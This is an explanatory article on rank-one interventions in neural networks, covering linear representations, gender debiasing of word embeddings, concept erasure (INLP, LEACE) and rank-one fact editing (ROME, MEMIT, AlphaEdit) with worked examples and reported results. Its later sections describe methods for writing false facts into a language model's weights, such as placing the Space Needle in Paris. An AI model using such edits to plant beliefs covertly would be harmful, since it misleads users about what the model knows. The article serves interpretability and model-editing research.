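# Rank-one interventions that remove, add or rotate a direction in a neural network

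## Directions in a network and rank-one changes to its weights

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called the activation, which researchers treat as a vector. A language model, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), computes such a vector for every token at every layer. These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Many properties of the text, such as its language or whether it is about a man or a woman, each correspond to a direction in the space of these vectors. The further an activation extends along the direction, the more strongly it represents that property. A rank-one intervention removes, weakens, strengthens or adds a single such direction, or rotates it into another. If the intervention changes the network's weights (its learned parameters),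 two vectors are enough to specify the change.

Researchers use these operations to find out what a network represents and to change its behaviour. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider practice of representation engineering in two steps. The first is to identify how a model represents a concept, and the second is to use that knowledge to modify the model's activations or weights.

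### The residual stream

Most large language models are transformers. Each token starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts it into a score for every possible next token.

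A layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" to it when it multiplies its own result by another matrix and adds the product to the stream. In an attention layer, W_Q, W_K and W_V read and W_O writes. W_Q and W_K determine which tokens to draw on, and W_V determines what to take from them. In an MLP, the first matrix reads and the last, the down-projection, writes. The matrices that write are typically the token embedding, the attention output and the MLP down-projection. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) lists these three as the places for an edit.

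Because the stream is a sum, whatever a layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this cancellation in trained networks, where some MLP neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions and so may subtract what they read. They also note that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that touches it, wouldn't change the model's behaviour. Individual coordinates are therefore not special, which is one reason to look for features along arbitrary directions.

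A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one. The usual explanation for how the stream can carry so much is superposition. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) restates the hypothesis that an activation is a sum of many more features than there are dimensions, few of them active at once, whose vectors are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. If that is right, removing one direction also removes a small part of every other feature that overlaps with it.

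### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning comes from word embeddings, which assign each word a vector. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that pairs of words with the same relationship differ by roughly the same vector. For example, "king" minus "queen" is roughly "man" minus "woman", so adding the man-to-woman difference to "king" gives a vector near "queen". The pattern is less consistent than this example suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) cite results in which GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogy tests but fell below 30% on a larger one.

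A later paper by Elhage and colleagues, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), popularised the linear representation hypothesis, which claims that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Counterexamples have refuted its strong form, that every feature a network uses is a direction. The weak form, that some features are directions, is hard to refute because any counterexample can be counted among the features that are not. Lee and colleagues propose tying each claim to a single model, layer, feature and dataset. An experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on the board game Othello illustrates why. Linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white ones in the network's activations with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when distinguishing "my" stones from "yours".

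*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the best-known formal statement. It separates three things people mean by a linear representation. The differences between paired words may all lie along one line (subspace), a linear function of the activation may predict the concept (measurement), or adding a vector may change the concept and leave others alone (intervention). The paper studies the last step of a language model, where the probability of word y after text x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), with λ(x) the vector for the text and γ(y) the vector for the word. It proves that if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all similar differences point the same way, the dot product of λ(x) with that shared direction gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king", up to a positive factor. The vector to add to λ(x)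 to change only this concept generally differs from the shared direction. It has a positive dot product with the shared direction and a zero dot product with the directions of all concepts that can vary independently of this one.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, most of them grammatical or lexical, in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words aligned with a common direction far more than the differences between random pairs did. The exception was the relation from a thing to its part. They also added the male-to-female vector for the prompt "Long live the", where the most likely next word had been "king". At the largest strength they tried, "queen" was the most likely next word and "king" had dropped out of the top five.

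This is good evidence for simple word-level concepts at the output. It is weaker evidence about the middle of the network, where most interventions take place. The proofs cover only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest directions and the strongest steering effects in intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) helps explain why linear structure arises. It proves that, in a simplified model where hidden concepts generate the text, learning to predict the next token produces linear representations whatever the architecture.

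Some features need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, and do the same with the months. They count a feature as two-dimensional when no rotation or shift of the coordinates splits it into two independent parts, or into two parts that never occur together. Interventions on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that the models use them for calendar arithmetic. A circle still lies in a plane, so the representation is linear in a looser sense. But a rank-one edit does not fully remove it, because removing one direction of the plane flattens the circle to a line, on which most of the days remain distinguishable.

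Equal steps along the circle of days need not produce equal changes in meaning. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle at constant speed. The output hardly changed near each day and changed fast in between. Mentioning a clock time shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and pushing the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

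### Estimating a direction

The commonest way to find a direction is the difference in means. One collects inputs that show the feature and inputs that do not, runs both sets through the model, and records the activation at a chosen layer and token. With h(x) for the activation on input x,

v = (mean of h(x) over inputs with the feature) − (mean of h(x) over inputs without it)

and dividing v by its length gives a unit direction d. Wehner and colleagues illustrate this with honesty: the contrasting prompts instruct the model to be honest or to lie, and the difference between the two groups of activations gives the honesty direction. Averaging cancels whatever the two sets have in common. It keeps everything that differs between them on average, intended or not, so if the honest prompts also happen to be longer, some of the "honesty" direction will be length.

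The alternative is a linear classifier, or probe. Training finds a weight vector w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive when the feature is present and negative when it is absent. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, cites work in which a simple probe separated true statements from false ones across many topics, and other work that found linear representations of place and time. Probes also pick up stray correlations. In an example from Park and colleagues, if the French texts in a dataset were mostly about men, a probe for French could learn to respond partly to maleness. Carefully matched pairs avoid this. A probe can show only that the information is present in the activation. An intervention is needed to find out whether later layers use it.

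The difference in means and the probe are also different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) illustrates this with a change of coordinates. Suppose someone rewrites a network so that the first entry of every activation is ten times as large, and adjusts the next layer to compensate. The first entry of the difference in means also grows tenfold, because it is a displacement between two activations. The first entry of the probe must shrink tenfold to keep the score the same. The difference in means is therefore suited to being added to activations, and the probe to measuring them. Using one as the other requires an extra assumption, usually the unstated one that the ordinary dot product is the right measure of angle and length. Training does not guarantee this, because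 many choices of coordinates give exactly the same predictions but different angles, as Park and colleagues show.

### The outer product and the rank-one update

The outer product of two vectors u and k, written u kᵀ, is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is u_i times k_j. With u = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1), its rows are (3, 1) and (6, 2). Every column is a multiple of u, and for that reason the matrix has rank one. Adding it to a weight matrix W changes the output for an input x as follows:

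(W + u kᵀ)x = Wx + (k·x)u

The right-hand side shows that every rank-one update adds the output direction u in proportion to k·x. The input direction k determines which inputs trigger the change and how strongly, so the output for an input perpendicular to k stays the same. In the terms of the previous paragraphs, k acts as a probe and u as a displacement. An MLP neuron works almost the same way, except that it applies a nonlinear function to its dot product before it writes. A rank-one update also has far fewer parameters than the matrix it changes. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, u and k together have 8,192 numbers, while the matrix has 16.8 million. LoRA, a method that trains low-rank updates while the original weights stay frozen, makes use of this difference.

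One family of rank-one updates serves to scale a feature up or down. Let W be a matrix that writes to the residual stream, and d a unit direction. The edited matrix is

W' = (I − a d dᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors as they are, and a is the strength. If W was going to write the vector h, then W' writes h − a(d·h)d, so it subtracts a times the component along d. At a = 1 that component disappears, and between 0 and 1 it shrinks. A negative a amplifies it, and a = 2 reverses its sign. Multiplying out gives W' = W − a d(Wᵀd)ᵀ, which is a rank-one update with u = −a d and k = Wᵀd. The dot product of k with the input is exactly the amount of the feature that W was about to write. The edit reaches only what this one matrix writes; other layers can still write along d.

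### A worked example in two dimensions

For example, the direction d = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The activation x = (5, 0) has a component along d of d·x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. So x splits into 3d = (1.8, 2.4) and a remainder (3.2, −2.4), which is perpendicular to d and has length 4. A second activation, y = (4, −3), has the same length as x but no component along d, since d·y = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

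| Operation | Result for x = (5, 0) | Component along d | Length | Result for y = (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 0) | 3 | 5 | (4, −3) |
| Remove (a = 1) | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 | 4 | (4, −3) |
| Double (a = −1) | (6.8, 2.4) | 6 | 7.21 | (4, −3) |
| Reflect (a = 2) | (1.4, −4.8) | −3 | 5 | (4, −3) |
| Add 2d | (6.2, 1.6) | 5 | 6.40 | (5.2, −1.4) |

Removal, doubling and reflection all depend on how much of d the input already has, so they leave y, which has none, unchanged. Glass and colleagues conclude that amplification cannot induce a feature that is absent. Addition makes the same shift of (1.2, 1.6) whatever the input. Doubling and addition also differ when the component is negative. For the input (−5, 0), whose component is −3, doubling gives −6 and moves the activation further from the feature, while adding 2d raises the component to −1. Because the shift from addition is constant,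 no edit to a weight matrix alone can reproduce it for every input. That requires a bias, a fixed vector that some layers add to their output.

Reflection is the only one of the four operations that keeps the length of x at 5. Rotation, which turns an activation through a chosen angle, also preserves length. Length matters because a transformer typically normalises the stream to a standard size before each layer. The part of x perpendicular to d has length 4 in every row of the table. This is 80% of the vector's length before any intervention, and doubling the component along d lowers it to 55%. After normalisation, the next layer therefore receives less of everything else that the activation carried.

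## Removing a direction from representations, from 2016

### Debiasing word embeddings

Researchers first removed directions from word embeddings, aiming to remove gender. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied 300-dimensional vectors that word2vec had learned from Google News articles. The vector arithmetic that completes "man is to king as woman is to ..." with "queen" also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker".

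To find a gender direction, they took ten word pairs, such as she–he, woman–man and mother–father, and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences are not parallel, partly because words have several meanings (one can "man" a station). They therefore ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A single direction, g, accounted for most of the variation.

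Their "hard debiasing" then has two steps. The neutralising step removes g from every word that is not gendered by definition, and rescales the result to length 1:

w' = (w − (g·w)g) / |w − (g·w)g|

Apart from the rescaling, this is removal at strength a = 1 with d = g. Words such as "mother" keep their gender component. The equalising step makes the two words in each gendered pair equally distant from every neutral word, so "babysit" ends up as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother".

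To test debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y" and showed each to ten crowd workers. The share that at least five workers judged stereotyped fell from 19% before debiasing to 6% after it. For the female counterpart of "doctor", the original embedding gave "nurse" and the debiased one gave "physician". Debiasing did little damage on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy, where scores changed by at most 0.4 points.

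The paper also described indirect bias, a subtler problem in which gender-neutral words are close to each other because of gender. For example, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football". After debiasing, "receptionist" dropped down the list of occupations nearest to "softball", but the paper had no ground truth for measuring the overall improvement.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured the gender bias that remained after hard debiasing. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors, excluding words gendered by definition, and clustered them into two groups without using labels. The groups matched the words' original bias for 99.9% of words before debiasing and 92.5% after. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly predicted the original bias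 of 98.25% of them before debiasing and 88.88% after. In the debiased vectors, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

The information survived because removing one direction out of 300 hardly changes the distances between words. The dot product of two word vectors is the product of their components along g plus the dot product of everything else. Occupation words had an average component along g of 0.08 in absolute value, so for two typical occupations the edit removes a term of about 0.006, and neighbouring words stay neighbours. Linear information survived too. The clustering algorithm, k-means, separates two groups with a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could also have reached 92.5%. At least one direction besides g, the direction on which ten pairs of explicitly gendered words differ, also separated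 "nurse" and "receptionist" from "captain" and "architect".

### Iterative nullspace projection

The next step was to learn the directions from labelled data. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the classifier's direction w from every vector, and trains a new classifier on the resulting vectors. This repeats until no classifier does better than guessing the most common class. Each round removes a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so n rounds on a two-class concept remove n dimensions.

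One round is rarely enough, because the direction that best separates two classes generally differs from the direction in which their means differ. A small example shows how. Let two equally large classes have means that differ by δ = (2, 0). Let the covariance matrix of the whole dataset, which records how much each coordinate varies and how much the two vary together, be

Σ = [[3, 1], [1, 1]]

If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the best linear classifier has the direction Σ⁻¹δ = (1, −1) and is right 84% of the time. The second coordinate contains no information about the class by itself, but it shares noise with the first, so the classifier subtracts it to cancel some of that noise. Removing the direction (1, −1) makes this classifier useless. But the class means still differ by (1, 1), and a new classifier along that direction is right 67% of the time.

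Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe embeddings of the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, which is chance. In another comparison, removing ten learned directions left linear accuracy at 54.4%, while removing the differences between ten hand-picked gendered word pairs left it at 80.7%. This supports Gonen and Goldberg's criticism that pairs like he–she miss much of the gender signal.

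The protection worked only against linear classifiers. A small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds. The neighbourhoods also stayed largely intact, as the correlation between a profession's original bias and the share of its neighbours with a given bias fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, used a single projection to remove only the difference between the two class means. This protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP did better on one test of stereotyped associations, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers had already stopped working. The extra rounds were therefore changing the space in ways unrelated to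 linear information about gender. Because the number of rounds depends on which direction each round removes, it does not establish Ravfogel and colleagues' conclusion that dozens to hundreds of directions span the gender subspace.

### When a linear classifier learns nothing

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why a single projection can be enough. They proved that a linear classifier can learn nothing about a concept exactly when every class has the same mean representation. Learning nothing means that no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant prediction under any convex loss function, which includes the usual training losses such as cross-entropy.

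One half of the proof assumes that all classes have the same mean. A linear predictor gives an input x the score b + w·x, so its average score over a class is b + w·(class mean), which is then the same for every class. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. Predicting that score for every input therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor.

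For the other half, if the class means differ, tilting the best constant predictor slightly along the difference between them lowers the cross-entropy, so the best linear predictor is not constant. Belrose and colleagues also show that the class means are equal exactly when every coordinate has zero covariance with every class label.

The restriction to convex losses matters. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 for one class, while for the other it is −1 with probability 75% and 3 with probability 25%. Both means are 0, so a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy can't use the coordinate to improve its predictions. Yet the rule "below −0.5" identifies 75% of the second class with no false positives. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. In this example, a linear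 score reaches an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

Groups can also have equal means over a whole dataset but different means within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender may be undetectable across all biographies in a collection but still detectable among those of nurses. In their biography experiments, they therefore trained each round's classifier on people from a single profession.

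### The smallest edit is an oblique projection

Many edits make the class means equal. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least on average. For two classes, a short derivation gives the formula. Let μ be the mean of the whole dataset, and consider rank-one edits of the form

x' = x − u(k·(x − μ))

An edit of this form changes the difference between the class means from δ to δ − u(k·δ). This is zero only if u = δ/(k·δ), so the output direction u must be a multiple of δ, while the input direction k can be any direction not perpendicular to δ.

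The simplest choice is k = δ, which gives plain removal of the difference in means. It already makes the class means equal and so defeats every linear classifier in the sense above. What remains is to choose k so that the edit is small. The average squared length of the change is

|δ|² (kᵀΣk)/(k·δ)²

and this is smallest when k is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. Substituting that gives LEACE for a two-class concept:

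x' = x − δ (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The edit measures the concept along its input direction, which is that of the best linear classifier in the earlier example, and removes it by shifting the representation along its output direction, the difference in means. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other edit made of a matrix and an offset, whatever its rank, can remove the concept with a smaller average change. Rank-one methods for editing single facts also use an inverse covariance to set the input direction.

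In the running example, δᵀΣ⁻¹ is (1, −1). For an input with x − μ = (3, 1), the numerator is (1, −1)·(3, 1) = 2 and the denominator is (1, −1)·(2, 0) = 2, so LEACE subtracts δ once and leaves (1, 1). Orthogonal removal of δ sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves (0, 1). The table compares both with one round of INLP, with all vectors measured from μ.

| Edit | Output direction | Input direction | Result for (3, 1) | Remaining difference in class means | Average squared change |
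|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of INLP | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Orthogonal removal of δ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 3 |
| LEACE | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 |

A projection is orthogonal if its output and input directions are the same, and oblique if they differ. Erasure requires only that the edit send δ to zero, and does not fix which subspace the points end up in. Earlier work assumed that erasure should use orthogonal projections because they move each point to the nearest point of a given subspace, but that argument applies only once the subspace is chosen.

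The oblique edit preserves more information than orthogonal removal because it uses the remaining coordinates to predict the one it overwrites. In the example, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the second, which is the value a linear regression would predict for the first. The second coordinate alone contains no information about the class. Orthogonal removal discards even the part of the first coordinate that can be predicted from the second.

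LEACE is also the smallest edit under every measure of length that comes from an inner product, because changing the measure changes only the factor |δ|², not the best k. LEACE therefore gives the same edit whichever coordinates the network uses, which avoids the difficulty that Yao and colleagues raised. The edit made by orthogonal removal of the difference in means generally does depend on the coordinates.

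For concepts with several classes, the general formula first "whitens" the data, rescaling and mixing the coordinates so that all directions have the same variance and none are correlated. It then orthogonally removes the directions that correlate with the labels and undoes the whitening. With two classes, there is at most one direction to remove.

Unlike orthogonal projection, LEACE's oblique projection can lengthen a vector measured from μ. In the example, it turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), whereas orthogonal removal would leave (0, 1) unchanged because it has no component along δ. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of some language models, the activations at certain layers grew without limit until the computation failed. They fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection just enough to stop the total variance from growing. Any such blend still makes the class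 means equal.

### Why the offset matters

The formula measures x from the mean μ rather than from zero. Dropping μ would shift every output by the same vector, so the class means would still be equal, but the shift can be large. Suppose the data in the example have mean μ = (10, 0), so that the input is x = (13, 1). LEACE maps this input to (11, 1). Without μ, the same matrix maps it to (1, 1), and the whole dataset moves ten units to the left. The average squared change rises from 2 to 102, almost all of it unrelated to the concept.

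The offset matters inside a network because later layers have learned to process activations centred on μ. It leaves an input with an average reading on the classifier unchanged, whereas an edit without it forces the reading to zero, a value that the unedited network may never produce. Edits to weight matrices, which became common in language models in 2024, lack this offset unless they also change a bias.

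### Decoding a concept and using it

Belrose and colleagues first tested LEACE on short biographies encoded by BERT, a transformer that turns text into vectors. Afterwards, a linear classifier could not predict gender better than chance, while the accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often the profession classifier was right for men and for women shrank from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors. This can happen because LEACE equalised the mean vectors of men and women across all biographies, while the gap is measured within each profession.

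The other use of erasure is to find out whether a model relies on a concept. Elazar and colleagues proposed "amnesic probing", which removes a concept from a model's activations and measures how much worse its predictions get. They used INLP, which makes their results hard to interpret. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common tag. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, after which a linear classifier could do no better than that guess.

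The two methods also gave different results about where BERT uses the information. INLP did the most damage at layer 6. With LEACE, BERT's ability to fill in missing words changed little before layer 8 and dropped most at layer 11. Linear probes detect parts of speech best in earlier layers, so the concept was not easiest to decode in the layers where removing it did the most harm.

Belrose and colleagues then erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of larger language models. They started at the first layer and fitted each edit to activations that already reflected the earlier edits. They measured how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, where fewer is better. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model needed 0.69 bits per byte unedited, and removing an equal number of random directions did not change this. LEACE raised it to 1.73. SAL, a method based on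 orthogonal projection, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 bits of a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token.

Both methods remove all linear information about parts of speech, so the difference between 1.73 and 3.24 comes from other damage to the representations. Someone who used only SAL, the orthogonal method, would greatly overestimate how much the model depends on the concept. But the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of the oblique projection, because SAL also lacks the offset. Even the figure for LEACE includes the effect of removing whatever else correlates with parts of speech.

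A small effect is just as hard to interpret. The model may not use the concept, or it may use a nonlinear trace of it that remains after the edit. A small network recovered gender from such a trace after INLP. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

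Good decoding does not guarantee an effective intervention either. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, found that the most discriminative direction they tested in language models was the least effective to ablate (remove while the model runs). The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. The direction (1, −1) best distinguishes the classes, but removing it leaves their means separated, whereas removing (1, 0) makes the means equal.

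## Writing a single fact with a rank-one update, from 2020

Erasure removes a feature from every input that has it, but a rank-one update can also change what a model outputs about a single subject, such as the Space Needle. It can do this if its input direction responds strongly to that subject and hardly at all to others. This use grew out of an older view of a weight matrix as a memory.

### A layer as a memory of keys and values

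A matrix W turns an input k into an output Wk, so one can treat k as a key and Wk as the value stored under it. If the keys have length 1 and are all perpendicular to each other, the matrix

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + ...

returns exactly v₁ for k₁, because the dot product of k₁ with every other key is zero. A matrix with N columns has room for only N such keys. With more than N, the keys overlap, and the best a matrix can do is keep the total squared error small.

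*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applied this view to networks that generate images. In one layer of such a network, the key is the list of features at one location in the image, and the value is the pattern the layer produces around that location. Similar parts of different images have similar keys, so storing a new value under one key changes a rule that applies to all images. To specify a rule, a user copied an object in one generated image, pasted it into another, and marked a few places where the same change should happen. In one example, the user pasted a rider's helmet onto a horse's head, and the edited network put hats on horses in new images.

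Some of these edits had rank one. A generator trained on photographs of churches had learned to produce watermarks. Among 1,000 of its images, 64 had visible watermark text in the middle and 26 had it at the bottom. A rank-one update to one layer removed all the visible text, while switching off the 30 neurons most associated with the text left six watermarks at the bottom. In a generator of kitchen scenes, adding a window normally brightens reflections on the table, but after a rank-one update, adding a window dimmed them.

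Restricting the direction of the change also limited side effects. An edit that replaced church domes with spires converted 92% of dome pixels and left the rest of the image almost unchanged, with a perceptual distance of 0.02 from the original. Training the same layer without the restriction converted 81% and changed the rest of the image far more, with a distance of 0.29.

### Deriving the update

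Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and called the result ROME, for rank-one model editing. ROME edits the down-projection of one MLP. The key is the vector of neuron activations that enters this matrix, and the value is the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream.

The edit has to meet one condition exactly: W'k* = v*, where k* is the key for the subject and v* is a value that makes the model produce the new fact. Among all matrices that meet it, ROME picks the one that changes the outputs for other keys least. With W' = W + Δ, the condition is Δk* = v* − Wk*, and the total disturbance to the existing keys k₁, k₂, ... is

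|Δk₁|² + |Δk₂|² + ...

Each row δ of Δ contributes δᵀCδ to this sum, where C = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + ... is the uncentred covariance of the keys, up to a constant factor that later cancels. The condition fixes the value of δ·k*. Minimising δᵀCδ with that value fixed (by Lagrange's method) requires Cδ to be a multiple of k*, so δ is a multiple of C⁻¹k*. This is true of every row, and the condition sets the multiples:

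W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The update has rank one because it has to meet only one condition, not because the derivation assumed that rank. Its output direction is the difference between the desired value and the current value, and its input direction is C⁻¹k*, which uses an inverse covariance much as LEACE does.

Any other key k receives a fraction of the edit equal to (k*ᵀC⁻¹k)/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). For example, suppose a layer stores two keys, (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the edit targets k* = (1, 0). Then

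C = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and C⁻¹k* = (1, −1)

The fraction for k* is 1, as required. For (1, 1) it is (1, −1)·(1, 1) = 0, so the edit leaves the output for that key unchanged. With C = I, the input direction would be (1, 0), and (1, 1) would receive the whole edit. However, protecting stored keys can disturb keys that the layer does not store. The key (0, 1) would receive none of the edit with C = I, but with the true C it receives the edit with its sign reversed. A real layer handles far more keys than it has dimensions, so ROME cannot leave them all unchanged and only minimises the total disturbance.

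### Finding the key and the value

Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. To find k*, they ran the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random prefixes, recorded the neuron activations at the name's last token, and averaged them. The key therefore depends on the subject and not on the question asked about it.

ROME finds the value v* by optimisation, since it has no closed formula. The optimiser searches for a vector that, when substituted for the MLP's output at that token, makes the model complete the prompt with the new answer. A second term in the objective penalises changes to the model's predictions after "[subject] is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after an edit that places it in Paris. The weights stay fixed during this search and change only when ROME inserts the key-value pair.

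The edit changes a fact only when it is stated in one order. Changing the completion of "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change the completion of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so the second prompt needs a separate edit.

### ROME's main test

Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements that a model initially considers unlikely. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. Efficacy is the success rate on the prompt used for the edit, and generalisation is the rate on paraphrases. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer remains more likely. The results for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, cover 7,500 statements, each edited separately:

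| Method | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a network trained to produce edits | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Every method in the table could insert the false answer. Only ROME generalised well with little damage to similar subjects, and it did about as well on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The scores compare only two answers, so they don't measure other kinds of damage. In a separate test, 15 volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from the limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

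### Damage from repeated edits

ROME was a research tool for making one edit at a time. Correcting a model in practice may take thousands of edits, and the small disturbances they cause accumulate. ROME also computes C only once, from ordinary text, so its formula does not specifically protect facts written by earlier edits.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes two phases of damage, in which the model gradually loses earlier edits, unrelated facts and other skills, and then collapses. With MEMIT, a successor to ROME that writes many facts at once across several layers, the collapse began after about 1,400 edits. GPT-2 XL had lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before that. ROME had a shorter gradual phase, and a single "disabling" edit could ruin the model. Some of this fragility may come from ROME's original implementation. In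 *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), a revised version preserved GPT-J's performance on other tasks through long sequences of edits, with slightly lower efficacy.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, changed the input direction to protect existing knowledge. They collected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and computed a projection P onto the directions that these keys do not use. An update multiplied by P has no effect on any of the collected keys. For the first edit of a single fact, their formula reduces to

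Δ = (v* − Wk*)(Pk*)ᵀ/(1 + k*ᵀPk*)

This is still a rank-one update, with Pk* as its input direction in place of C⁻¹k*. ROME gives more weight to directions that other keys seldom use, and AlphaEdit uses only those directions. The 1 in the denominator comes from a penalty on large updates, which makes the edit stop slightly short of v*. For later edits, AlphaEdit adds a term that protects the facts already written.

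The method works only if some directions are unused. In the two-dimensional example, the two stored keys span the whole plane, so P would be zero and no edit would be possible. Real layers also seldom have strictly unused directions, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in the keys' covariance is below 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only keys that resemble the sample.

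After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, made in successive batches of 100, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 99% on CounterFact, compared with 64% for ROME and 66% for MEMIT. Its specificity was 68%, better than ROME's 49% and MEMIT's 52% but below the unedited model's 89%. AlphaEdit's edits still affected similar subjects, despite the proof that preserved knowledge is unaffected.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely reproduced AlphaEdit's efficacy and specificity and extended the sequence to 10,000 edits. Performance held through 3,000 edits, the most Fang and colleagues had tried, and deteriorated after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer model families such as Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' general abilities and changed when they refused requests.

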